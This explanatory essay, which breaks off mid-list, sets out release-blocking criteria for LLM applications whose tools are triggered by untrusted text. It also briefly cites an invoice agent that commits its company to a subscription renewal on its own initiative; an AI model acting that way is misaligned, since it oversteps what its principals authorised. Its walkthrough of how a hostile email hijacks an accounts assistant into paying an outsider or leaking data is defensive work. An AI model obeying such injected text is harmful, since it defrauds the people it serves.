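# Stop-ship criteria for LLM applications with privileged tools and untrusted inputs

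## How untrusted text can misuse an application's tools

An LLM application is a program that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and acts on the reply. Some, like a chatbot on a shop's website, do little more than answer questions. Others answer a company's mail, edit files, run commands or move money, and many of these take in text written by strangers. A stranger who words that text well may get the application to do something its owner never wanted. Whoever releases such an application has to decide which faults are bad enough to block the release. Engineers call these conditions stop-ship criteria. Choosing them requires understanding how the misuse works, starting with how a program and a model normally exchange text.

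### From text to action

On its own, a language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes functions, known as tools, and lists the parameters each one takes. For example, a hypothetical accounts assistant reads the emails that suppliers send to a company and has two tools, `pay_invoice(payee_account, amount, reference)` and `send_email(to, body)`.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes tool calling in five steps. The program sends the model a prompt and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given parameters. The program runs the function, then sends the output to the model in a second request. The model responds with a final text or more tool calls. The accounts assistant might go through this loop twice for one invoice, once to pay it and once to write to the supplier.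 Each later request includes the earlier messages, so an email that came in at the start is still part of the input when the model generates the payment call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The developer's own code runs most tools, and Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search. Either way, ordinary code handles the model's request and can reject it before it takes effect. If that code doesn't check the request, the request runs with whatever permissions the program has.

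### One stream of text

The model behind the accounts assistant receives the company's rules, the clerk's request and the supplier's email joined together, though the developer thinks of them as separate inputs. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes how the Anthropic API combines the tool definitions, their configuration and the developer's own text into a single system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation). Tool output comes back later in a user message, the same kind of message that carries the clerk's requests.

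In the format that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, every message becomes a stretch of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Special marker tokens show where the message begins and ends and which role it has (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). The model has learned to rank these roles when instructions conflict, with tool output at the bottom, but no separate mechanism stops text in tool output from influencing the reply. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), the root cause is that a single attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, handles the whole input without any built-in distinction between instructions and data.

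Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the visitor's input as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, without separating commands from data, and he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully prevented.

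Models do learn some internal separation between instructions and user input. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports a statistic for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, that is higher when the model's internal states for the two kinds of text differ more. It was about 0.61 where text enters the model, rose to about 0.91 at layer 8, and then fell through every later layer measured, down to layer 31 near the output. So the model partly separates the two kinds of text, then loses some of the distinction before it produces a reply. The result supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because it comes from one small model and 300 samples from each collection of text, and the collections may differ in style as well as in role.

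### Borrowed authority

Prompt injection is the use of text to override the instructions an application gives its model. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text, typically to get around the application's restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. Researchers had mostly assumed that the user supplied the text until Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that the application will later read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

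An outsider needs no access to the application to misuse its tools. Greshake and colleagues listed several ways to deliver malicious instructions, including web pages that a search will retrieve (the text can be invisible to a human reader), emails that an assistant will process, and passages that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they built around GPT-4. They also named the email assistant as a likely target, since it can read a message, look up personal data and send mail, including mail that carries the same instructions to the next victim. Their demonstrations established that these attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed against a given application.

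Security engineers called this kind of fault a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file a user named, and when a user named the billing file, it overwrote the records. The compiler had used its own permission to change a file that the user had no right to change.

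The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when its developers wrote it. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, with no way to state which applied to a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user who wants output in a particular file must then give the compiler a capability for that file, because a file name alone is not enough.

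In the accounts assistant, a tool call combines an account number from a supplier's email with the company's permission to pay. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because Hardy's kind of repair removes the confusion from an ordinary program, but nothing comparable works for a model. He therefore tells designers to assume the worst case, in which a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the tools.

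### Why danger takes two ingredients

A privileged tool is one that can read private data or take an action that an outsider has no right to take. Both of the accounts assistant's tools are privileged because one moves the company's money and the other writes in the company's name. Untrusted content is any text the application reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written, such as an email, an attachment or a web page.

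Suppose the assistant can pay invoices but reads only what the finance staff type. The model may make mistakes, and a dishonest clerk may misuse it, but an outsider cannot add text to its input. Now suppose instead that it reads every supplier's email but can only show the clerk a summary. A hostile email can falsify the summary, and Greshake and colleagues warned that users may rely too much on such output. That harm is real, but the clerk can open the original email and still has to make the payment. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) make the same point about errors in general in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, noting that once a model can modify files or run code, a mistake becomes a concrete failure instead of just incorrect text.

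A better-known version of the idea is the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An application with all three can leak private data. The accounts assistant would have them even without `pay_invoice` if it could search the company's records, because `send_email` can carry the data out. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows at most two of the properties in a session without human approval. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, called both ideas helpful but incomplete because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two properties present. Invoice fraud can work this way, because an assistant with no access to private data can still send the attacker money.

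### A hostile invoice, from inbox to payment

In the illustration, a clerk has asked the assistant to deal with the day's invoices, one of which an outsider sent in the name of a real supplier.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the attack here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrival | The email reaches the inbox. It gives a new bank account and contains text that directs the assistant to pay. | A mail filter that rejects forged senders. It does not help if the outsider controls the supplier's real mailbox. |
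| 2. Collection | The program adds the email's text to its next request to the model. | A program that withholds `pay_invoice` from any request containing a stranger's text. |
| 3. Processing | The model handles the company's rules, the clerk's request and the email as one sequence. | Training, markers around the email, or a detector for injected instructions. Each lowers the odds of success. |
| 4. Tool call | The model outputs a call to `pay_invoice` with the outsider's account as `payee_account`. | A narrower tool. If the program takes the account from the company's supplier register, the model has no account number to fill in. |
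| 5. Decision | The program receives the call. | A rule in the program that refuses accounts missing from the register, or a person who notices the new account and telephones the supplier. |
| 6. Payment | The program sends the order to the bank with the company's credentials. | A spending limit, or a delay on first payments to a new account. |
| 7. Aftermath | The bank's confirmation returns to the model, which may call `send_email` to tell the "supplier". | Logs and alerts. They can prevent a second payment, but the money from this one has left. |

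Withholding the tool at step 2 follows a rule that David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. No company would let a random correspondent call `pay_invoice`, so a model reading that correspondent's email should not be able to call it either. This strict rule would also remove most of the reason for having an accounts assistant.

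The outcome of steps 4 and 5 depends on `payee_account`, a privileged parameter. Privileged parameters are values in a tool call that decide who is affected or how much, such as `amount` or the `to` field in `send_email`. Providers offer settings that force a tool call into its declared format, but these don't block a criminal's account number, which has the same format as a supplier's. OpenAI's guide more usefully advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. Its example is a refund tool with no parameters, where the program supplies the order number. The guide recommends this to make tool calls more reliable, but the approach is also close to Hardy's remedy, because the text that names the target no longer comes from an outsider.

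The rule at step 5 is a policy check, which ordinary code enforces outside the model. It covers a case that a detector at step 3 misses. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, distinguish three ways untrusted content does harm. The model may mistake injected text for its user's instructions, a value may flow from one source into a tool parameter where it does not belong, or the content may skew the model's judgment without giving any order. An invoice that states the wrong bank account but otherwise looks like every other invoice belongs to the second kind. A detector that looks for instructions finds none, and the clerk did ask for the invoices to be dealt with, so the payment would go to the outsider if the register check did not refuse it.

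A check against the supplier register would not stop every improper payment. A genuine supplier who bills twice for the same delivery, and explains persuasively why the second invoice is owed, would pass because they are already in the register. Catching the duplicate requires comparing the invoice with orders and past payments, or having a person review it.

As of 2026, nobody has removed the weakness at step 3. Fogel described prompt injection as an unsolved architectural problem, and Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives the same root cause in reporting on OWASP's 2026 report on agent security. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary. Training helps. In *LLMON* (2026), researchers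 trained mid-sized models on about 3.4 million examples with explicitly labelled blocks of instructions and data. The trained models carried out the designated instruction more than 83% of the time, as judged by another model. That is a large gain over the untrained models, but they could still fail in up to about one case in six, and the test used competing instructions rather than a determined attacker. Qu and colleagues compared eleven defences, some of which work outside the model, and found that none covered both malicious tools and all three kinds of harm.

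### What a stop-ship criterion is

If nobody can guarantee that the model will resist a hostile email, the company must decide what other conditions the accounts assistant has to meet before it goes live. A stop-ship criterion is a condition, set in advance, that blocks release if it isn't met, until someone fixes the fault or formally waives the condition. One criterion for this assistant might be that the program must not pay into an account whose number comes only from an email, which a tester can check.

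A warning does not delay a release. A test report could say "The assistant may follow instructions contained in emails", and everyone could agree with it and still release the assistant on schedule. Scheduling a fix for later, such as building the register check next quarter, adds a plan but does not delay the release either. Many faults need no more than that. For Windows versions already in use, Microsoft by default defers a reported flaw that falls below its severity bar and considers it for the next version. Deferring the payment fault in the same way would give outsiders three months to exploit it.

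Setting a stop-ship condition in advance keeps deadline pressure from weakening it. Microsoft (2010), explaining the "bug bar" its teams use to classify security flaws, pointed out that attackers will exploit a vulnerability even if the team found it a week before a deadline. A formal waiver allows exceptions to the condition. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* requires each exception to have approval from a manager senior enough for the risk, a repair plan, and an expiry date. If the flaw is still there on that date, someone must approve the exception again.

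## How security engineering decides whether software may ship

Microsoft's rules on exceptions are part of its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a sequence of security tasks that product teams carry out from planning to release. The SDL grew out of the "security pushes" of early 2002, when Microsoft trained whole product groups and had them review and test their code for flaws. Many companies have a release gate, a decision point that software must pass before it reaches users. Microsoft has also published who checks software at its gate, what they check and who can overrule them.

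### Criteria first, then a review

In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) describe a process in which a product team first asks the company's central security team for an advisor. The advisor tells the product team which security milestones and exit criteria it must meet, based on the project's size, complexity and risk. The company sets basic ship criteria for all its software, and a team can add its own during design. For instance, a team updating a product that attackers already target might hold back the new version until no outsider has reported a vulnerability in it for some time.

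For the accounts assistant, the design stage would be the time to adopt the rule about account numbers that come only from an email. The rule is easy to follow then because nobody has built the payment feature yet.

The central security team carries out the Final Security Review near the end of development, with the developers' help. In 2005 it took place two to six months before the software was finished. In Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 description of the release stage, teams had to schedule it for four to six weeks before release, and it could take from a few days to six weeks. Reviewers read the team's threat models, which list what the software has to protect, how an attacker could reach it and what stands in the way. They also check the results of the testing tools and look again at security issues that the team deferred or rejected. Lipner and Howard had reviewers re-examine bugs that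 were first filed as security bugs and later judged to have no effect on security, which makes it harder for a team to shorten its list by relabelling bugs.

The review can end in three ways. A project passes if the team has corrected every issue the reviewers found. It passes with exceptions if some requirements remain unmet but the advisor and the team agree on an acceptable compromise. The advisor then identifies the exceptions and certifies the rest, and the team logs the remaining issues for the next release. If they cannot agree, the advisor cannot approve the project and it cannot ship. The team must then either correct the problem or escalate it to senior management for a decision.

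Only the final release had to pass this review. Microsoft let teams publish early alpha and beta versions for testers before those versions met the security requirements. That may be tolerable for a word processor, but a beta version of the accounts assistant with access to the real bank account could lose the company's money on its first day.

### Who can waive a requirement

A team that cannot meet an SDL requirement must ask the security advisor for an exception, preferably well before the final review. The advisor may grant it if the overall risk is tolerable. If the request is escalated, people senior to both sides decide. The advisor and the team write a joint report that describes the risk and explains why the team wants to release anyway. The report usually goes to the executive who runs the business unit and the executive responsible for company-wide security and privacy.

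Besides the repair plan and expiry date, Microsoft now asks teams to record why they need the exception and how they will reduce the risk in the short term. Managers must review the exception again if the risk changes. Suppose the accounts assistant had to go live before its register check worked. The team might record that the company had not finished its supplier register, and commit to capping the assistant's payments at £500 a day until the check was finished, within thirty days. A finance director who signs this exception knows roughly how much money she is putting at risk.

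In 2012, the advisor came from outside the product team. Microsoft's current guidance specifies only the level of management that must approve an exception, so a company copying it would benefit from adding a rule that the approver can't be the person whose deadline is at stake.

It is less clear how much room the review leaves for judgement. Lipner and Howard wrote that it "is not simply a pass/fail exercise". Its purpose was to give senior managers an overall picture of how well the software would withstand attack, and if reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the team was supposed to return to an earlier phase and deal with the cause. By 2012 Microsoft had a much stricter rule that no release could pass with a known vulnerability at any of the four ratings (Critical, Important, Moderate or Low).

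However, the 2012 document also allows a pass with exceptions and tells teams to log security issues they have not addressed. Microsoft does not make clear whether an exception can cover a known flaw with a rating. Exceptions may have been meant only for process requirements, such as using a tool that a team could not run, but the instruction to log unaddressed security issues fits poorly with that reading.

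The two approaches can still work together. Suppose reviewers find five wordings of an email that make the assistant pay a stranger. The hard rule stops the release until the team has dealt with all five. It takes judgement to see that a sixth wording probably exists, and that the team should change how `pay_invoice` gets its account number.

### When missing evidence blocks a release

Microsoft immediately failed any team that did not follow the procedures of its Final Security Review, whether through carelessness or dishonesty, even if no one had found a flaw. Grounds for failure included leaving required information undocumented and claiming, against the evidence, that the SDL did not apply to a product or that the product had already passed. These cases always went straight to the executives. The review could not begin until the team had finished its earlier security reviews and run every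 mandatory tool.

One of the mandatory tests was fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. Microsoft's *Phase 4*, which covers the testing stage, required teams to fuzz any code that parses files if its input could have crossed a trust boundary, a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. For Windows and Mac software, a team had to run at least 500,000 iterations, including at least 250,000 since it last found or fixed a serious bug. A team that fixed such a bug at iteration 400,000 had to continue to 650,000. Code that reads network traffic had to handle 100,000 malformed packets without error.

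The source of the input triggered this duty, even if nobody suspected a bug in the parser. The same reasoning supports blocking the release of an LLM application that has had no injection testing. A supplier's email crosses a trust boundary to reach the model, and the team has little idea how the model will respond to hostile text until someone tests it.

The analogy weakens once testing starts. A crash is easy to recognise, but a payment looks the same whether or not it was proper, so testers of the accounts assistant first need a written definition of a harmful tool call. Fuzzing tools also work largely by producing malformed input in bulk, but an injected instruction can be good English, and a person may have rewritten it several times to get past the defences. Even for ordinary parsers, Lipner and Howard warned that fuzzing runs for a limited number of cycles and may miss bugs.

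The biggest difference is that a model's weakness to injected text cannot be repaired the way a parser bug can. A developer who fixes a parser can restart the count with a reasonable hope of finishing, but a team that relied on the model alone might restart it indefinitely. Microsoft's precedent is a good reason to require the test and to refuse a release without its results, but it does not supply a pass mark for injection.

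### The bug bar

The fuzzing rule and the final review both depend on an agreed way to rank flaws. Microsoft uses a bug bar, a published table that assigns a severity to each kind of vulnerability and so determines which ones a team must repair. Microsoft tells teams never to relax the bar once they have set it, although they should update it as threats change.

Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, published as an illustration, shows how such a table works. A flaw that lets an anonymous outsider run any code on a server is Critical, or Important if the attacker has to log in first. On a personal computer, the rating depends partly on what the victim has to do. A flaw that lets an attacker take over the machine when the victim previews an email is still Critical, because previewing email is ordinary use. If the victim has to click through a yes/no prompt, the flaw is Important. User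 interaction cannot lower the rating further when the attacker gains privileges they should not have.

Microsoft's sample is inconsistent about how good a warning prompt has to be. One part requires warnings to be necessary, explained, actionable and tested. Another lowers the rating whenever there is any prompt, even for users who are likely to click through it, such as a clerk who approves forty payments a day.

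Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to the bug bar that covered threats such as poisoned training data and stolen models, but not prompt injection. Microsoft added that later under the name "command injection". In *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, Microsoft explained that the ability to insert text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. It also excluded cases where only the attacker is affected.

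In its current table for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An injection that lets the attacker extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf, is Critical if it requires no user interaction and Important if it requires some, such as one or more clicks. Microsoft treats injections that only influence the model's output separately.

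Microsoft publishes this AI table as a guideline for triage, or sorting reported flaws, and its staff also consider how easy each flaw is to exploit. Using the table to decide whether an application may ship is an inference, but a small one, because the Final Security Review already had teams compare their security issues with the release's own criteria or, if it had none, with the standard bug bar. A team that uses the table this way has to decide in advance how much ease of exploitation counts, or someone will argue just before the release that the attack is too difficult to matter.

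### Rating the accounts assistant

The hostile invoice makes the assistant pay an outsider, which is a privileged action. The flaw is therefore Critical if the attack works without any user action and Important if the user has to do something.

If the program processes each email as it arrives, exploiting the flaw requires no user action, so the flaw is Critical. The rating is less obvious if a clerk asks the assistant every morning to deal with the day's invoices. Read literally, typing that request is user interaction. But the clerk was doing ordinary work and did not single out the hostile email, much like a person previewing mail in the sample bug bar, so Critical seems the better rating. If the criterion blocks release for both levels, there is no need to settle which one applies.

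Applied to different versions of the assistant, Microsoft's wording gives these ratings:

| Version of the assistant | What a hostile email could achieve | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pays invoices as emails arrive | A payment to the outsider | Critical |
| Pays when the clerk asks it to deal with the day's invoices | A payment to the outsider | Critical, or Important if the clerk's request counts as interaction |
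| Asks the clerk to approve each payment | A payment to the outsider, if the clerk approves it | Important |
| Pays only accounts in the supplier register, but sends emails to anyone without asking | A message in the company's name, or private data if the assistant can search company records | Critical or Important, depending on what starts the run |
| Can only show the clerk a summary | A false summary | Neither rating applies |

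The register check in the fourth version stops the stolen payment but doesn't cover `send_email`. A team that rated only the payment path would ship an assistant with an equally severe flaw in its other tool.

A second gap is that Microsoft's entry for prompt injection covers injected instructions, and an invoice that states the wrong bank account contains none. Such an invoice might belong under the neighbouring entry for input perturbation, where an attacker alters a valid input so that the model produces an incorrect output. That entry has the same two ratings for the same effects. But a model that copies the account number printed on an invoice has arguably made no error. A criterion based on the effect, such as a payment to an account that is not in the register, covers the case whichever entry it belongs to.

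### How Chrome blocks a release

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, uses severity ratings to block releases. Each new version goes through a series of channels, including Beta for early users and then Stable for the general public. Under Chromium's *Security Fields, Hotlists, and Issue Access / Visibility*, a high or medium severity security regression (a fault that a newer version introduces) blocks the Stable release, and a critical one already blocks Beta. An automated system applies these blocks.

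Chromium's *Severity guidelines* define these levels by what an attacker could do. A critical flaw lets the attacker read or write anything on the computer with the user's full privileges. A typical high severity flaw lets one website impersonate another or read its data. Medium severity covers flaws that expose limited amounts of information or do harm only in combination with other flaws. Low severity regressions don't automatically block a release, so the rule is more lenient than Microsoft's 2012 rule.

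Flaws already in the Stable version get a deadline instead. Chromium aims to have a patch on all users' machines in under 30 days for critical flaws and under 60 days for high-severity ones. Holding back the next version would not protect people from a flaw they already have. A first release has no earlier version, so every flaw in it is new to its users. The accounts assistant would therefore get no allowance for old flaws when it first went live.

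Chromium drops the block if the flaw cannot affect anyone who uses the default settings, for example because the feature is switched off. A feature does not count as switched off if it is on for even 1% of users or if an attacker could influence the switch. The company could apply the same idea by releasing the assistant with `pay_invoice` disabled and letting it prepare payments for the clerk to make by hand. The program itself would have to disable the tool, because an attacker's email could lead the model to ignore an instruction in the prompt not to pay.

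People can still overrule the automation. Chromium's *Release Blockers*, which covers bugs of every kind, lets anyone on the team add or remove a block if they explain why in writing, though the release managers have the final say. It advises blocking when in doubt. It also advises engineers to assume the worst about bugs in code that few people have used, since the first symptom may be a small part of a larger problem. Most of the code in a new LLM application has had few users.

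### Europe's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

Microsoft and Chromium wrote their own rules and can change them, but many software makers will soon face a legal rule as well. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. One requirement, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), is that such products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". It applies where relevant, based on a risk assessment the manufacturer must carry out.

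The ban is not yet in effect. Most of the Act's obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A separate duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours began on 11 September 2026. The ban on shipping is wider because it also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

Many LLM applications will fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026, explains that the Act covers software only if the maker supplies it to users to run on their side. Software that users only access remotely is usually not covered. The Act would therefore cover the accounts assistant if a vendor sold it as a program to install, together with any remote processing that the vendor developed and the program needs. It would usually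 not cover the same assistant offered through a web browser. It seems that an assistant a company builds for its own accounts department would usually not be covered either, because the company has not supplied it to anyone.

For products within its scope, the Act leaves less room for business reasons than Microsoft's process. A Microsoft team that escalates typically has a business justification, which executives can accept. According to the law firm Orrick, the Commission expects manufacturers to judge risk against the legal standard, regardless of their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and it leaves some flexibility over timing. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that manufacturers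 do not have to fix every known vulnerability immediately and may weigh a short delay when they find an exploitable one just before release.

### Does a weakness to injection count?

Language models are generally vulnerable to injection. This weakness is publicly known, and attackers can exploit it. Read literally, the ban could keep every product built on such a model off the European market.

That reading goes too far, because the Act treats a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, and this depends on the product. An assistant that can only summarise emails shares the general weakness but offers an attacker little. The ban also depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the Act's opening recitals give the aim as products with "fewer vulnerabilities" rather than none (Council of the EU, 2024). Microsoft similarly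 does not count the mere ability to insert text as a vulnerability.

Once a tester has shown that an email can make a particular product pay a stranger, the maker knows that the product has a flaw an outsider can exploit. The maker could hardly defend itself by saying that all language models have this problem, because its own code lacks the register check.

The hardest case is an untested product whose design leaves the path from email to payment open. Its manufacturer might claim to know of no exploitable vulnerability. If the ban were the only rule, manufacturers would benefit from not testing. But they must also assess the risks and test their products effectively and regularly for as long as they support them. Orrick adds that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough. No authority can have enforced the ban yet, so it is unsettled whether an untested path counts as a known vulnerability.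 The manufacturer would be safer treating it as one, whether or not a tester has used it.

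## First position: block the release when the design is unsafe

The first position is to block the release if untrusted text could trigger a privileged tool and there is no safeguard outside the model to prevent it. For example, an application that reads email and can make payments shouldn't ship if a stranger's email could trigger a payment and only the model could prevent it, even if the application has passed every attack test so far.

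### The argument from design

The case for this position runs in five steps:

1. A language model may obey any text it reads.
2. Attackers can write some of the text that this application reads.
3. If the model obeys them, its tool calls can do harm that nobody can reverse.
4. A check outside the model can refuse those calls whatever the text says.
5. An application without such a check therefore has a defect, and its developers can know this before release.

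The argument assumes only that a model may follow an attacker's instructions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) accepts that results vary between attempts and that developers can lower the odds. But he distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways and 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

Some arithmetic supports him. If each hostile email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 14 emails, and a more than 99% chance after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one email will probably catch an identical copy, but an attacker can reword a failed email and send it again.

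A model that obeyed only one hostile email in ten million might be safer than the clerk, but a team would have to show odds that low by testing against people who keep adjusting their text, and the result would apply only to the model it tested. The *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), whose security controls thousands of organisations use, lists updates by the model's provider among the risks that are new with LLMs. A company could test its assistant in March and be running a different model in April without having changed its own code, while the register check would work the same way in both months.

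The possible harm also depends on the design. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide to agents (LLM applications that choose their own steps), defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For an accounts assistant with no checks, that is a payment as large as the bank allows. With a register check and a £500 daily cap, the maximum is £500 sent to a genuine supplier, which the company can probably get back. Leaked data is harder to recover than money because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

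Code that compares two account numbers doesn't interpret the email, so no wording in the email can make it accept a mismatch. David C therefore tells designers to concentrate on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that limit what the system can do, more than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Still, a check blocks only what its developers thought to forbid, and it can contain bugs or rely on an outdated register.

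Treating the missing check as a defect matches how reviewers handle SQL injection. They report a database query built from a visitor's raw input as a flaw without first breaking into the website. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of compromises before better defaults made it rare. He fears the same pattern with prompt injection. The comparison is imperfect because a parameterised query leaves the website working exactly as before, while a policy check may also stop the assistant from doing legitimate work. The argument is therefore most convincing where the check would block little legitimate work.

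None of these writers states the position in quite these words. Willison advises people who combine tools, and David C advises designers. OpenAI's checklist for deciding which agents are ready for production comes closest to a release gate. Turning such advice into stop-ship criteria means setting the conditions early, as Microsoft's process does. Five conditions follow from the argument.

### Untrusted content sets a privileged parameter

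The accounts assistant fails this condition if the account number in a `pay_invoice` call can come from an email and no policy check stands between the call and the bank. The general rule for a tool call *c* is:

allow(*c*) only if, for every *p* in P(*c*): S(*p*) ⊆ T(*p*), or policy(*p*, *c*) = allow

P(*c*) is the set of privileged parameters in the call *c*. S(*p*) is the set of sources that influenced the value of *p*, and T(*p*) is the set of sources that the company trusts for that parameter. The program may run the call only if, for every privileged parameter, the company trusts all the sources that influenced its value or the parameter passes the policy.

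Trust depends on the parameter and on what the model has read. The company trusts the clerk to choose which invoices to handle, but not to raise her own spending limit. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call just before it runs and treats any value derived from untrusted input as untrusted. Applied strictly, this means that once the model has read a supplier's email, the program can't trust the amount in a tool call just because the clerk typed the same figure earlier. It has to compare the two figures or fill in the amount itself.

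The rule doesn't protect tools that have no parameters, because there is nothing to check and every call passes. A hostile message could therefore trigger a refund tool that takes its order number from the program. A team can fix this by treating the choice of tool as a privileged parameter too. That choice can matter even without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract.

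For the accounts assistant, the rule works out as follows:

| Parameter | Where its value may come from | Rule that must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of `pay_invoice` | The clerk's request to deal with the day's invoices | The company has an open order with this supplier and has received the goods |
| `payee_account` | The supplier register | It is the registered account of the supplier named on the order |
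| `amount` | The order, or the invoice if its figure is lower | It is no more than the unpaid part of the order and keeps the day's total under the cap |
| `reference` | The invoice | It has the format of an invoice number, and the company has not paid that number before |
| Choice of `send_email` | The clerk's request | The message concerns an invoice that the clerk asked the assistant to handle |
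| `to` | The supplier register | It is the registered contact of the supplier named on the order |
| `body` | A fixed template, or a draft by the model | The program fills in the template from company records, or the clerk approves the exact text |

`payee_account` should be tied to the order. If it only had to appear somewhere in the register, a dishonest supplier could send an invoice in a rival's name and have the money paid into its own registered account. An outsider can still quote a real order number, but the money then goes to the supplier who is owed it. The `reference` field appears on the payee's bank statement, so a hijacked model could use it to leak company information a few characters at a time.

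The rule also has to catch plain false data, such as the invoice whose only fault is a wrong account number. Qu and colleagues define a security property for each of their three kinds of harm, and two of these properties would miss this invoice. One requires every action to trace back to a real user's instruction, as this payment does. The other protects the model's judgment:

J(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = J(*q*, *d*)

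*J* is the agent's decision, *q* is the user's request, and *d* is the data the agent must read. The decision must stay the same when an attacker adds text *δ* that doesn't change the right answer, such as boasting in a paper under review. A false account number on an invoice is different, because anyone with only the invoice to go on would conclude that the money should go to the criminal's account. Even a model that is never swayed by irrelevant text would conclude the same.

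Their requirement that values in tool calls be restricted according to where the data came from catches the false number. Nobody has to decide whether the email was an attack, because an account number from an email is rejected unless it matches the register. CaMeL, a defence by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, also illustrates the need to restrict values by source. As Qu and colleagues describe it, CaMeL takes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so untrusted text can't add a step, but it still tracks the data that flows into each call and applies policies to it.

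To clear this condition, the team needs a completed table like the one above and a test that bypasses the model. A tester calls the program's payment function directly with an unregistered account, as a fully hijacked model would, and the program must refuse. The result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing hostile emails, and the team can repeat the test whenever it changes the program. The smallest repair is to delete `payee_account` from the tool and have the program look up the account from the order. This takes little code if the company already keeps a reliable supplier register; otherwise, most of the work will be building one.

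Inspecting and approving a tool once doesn't always make it safe to skip checks on individual calls. Li and colleagues show why with a hypothetical email add-on whose code always sends a message and whose written description tells the model what to put in it. Two versions have the same code and interface, but one description gives a fixed template and the other tells the model to copy a password. If reviewers can't distinguish the harmless version from the leaking one with the evidence they have, no sound approval process can drop the per-call check for either. Better evidence might distinguish them, so inspection still has some value, but the release review should also confirm that each call is checked.

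### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The parameter rule doesn't stop every leak. A registered supplier could send an invoice containing a request for its competitors' prices, and the reply would go to an approved address. The second condition therefore blocks any application that combines private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside in a single run without approval.

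Willison lists 17 products and features in which researchers found leaks through this lethal trifecta, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The list contains only successful attacks, so it can't show how often attacks succeed. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these leaks, usually by closing the channel through which a hijacked model could send data out.

It is easy to overlook the ways data can leave an application. A web address can carry data out when a tool requests it, when the application loads an image from it, or when the user clicks a link to it. Willison is particularly worried about people who combine tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools, because no single vendor sees the combination. In one case, a single MCP tool for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three ingredients,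 because it could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies its limit of two properties per session to broader categories, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
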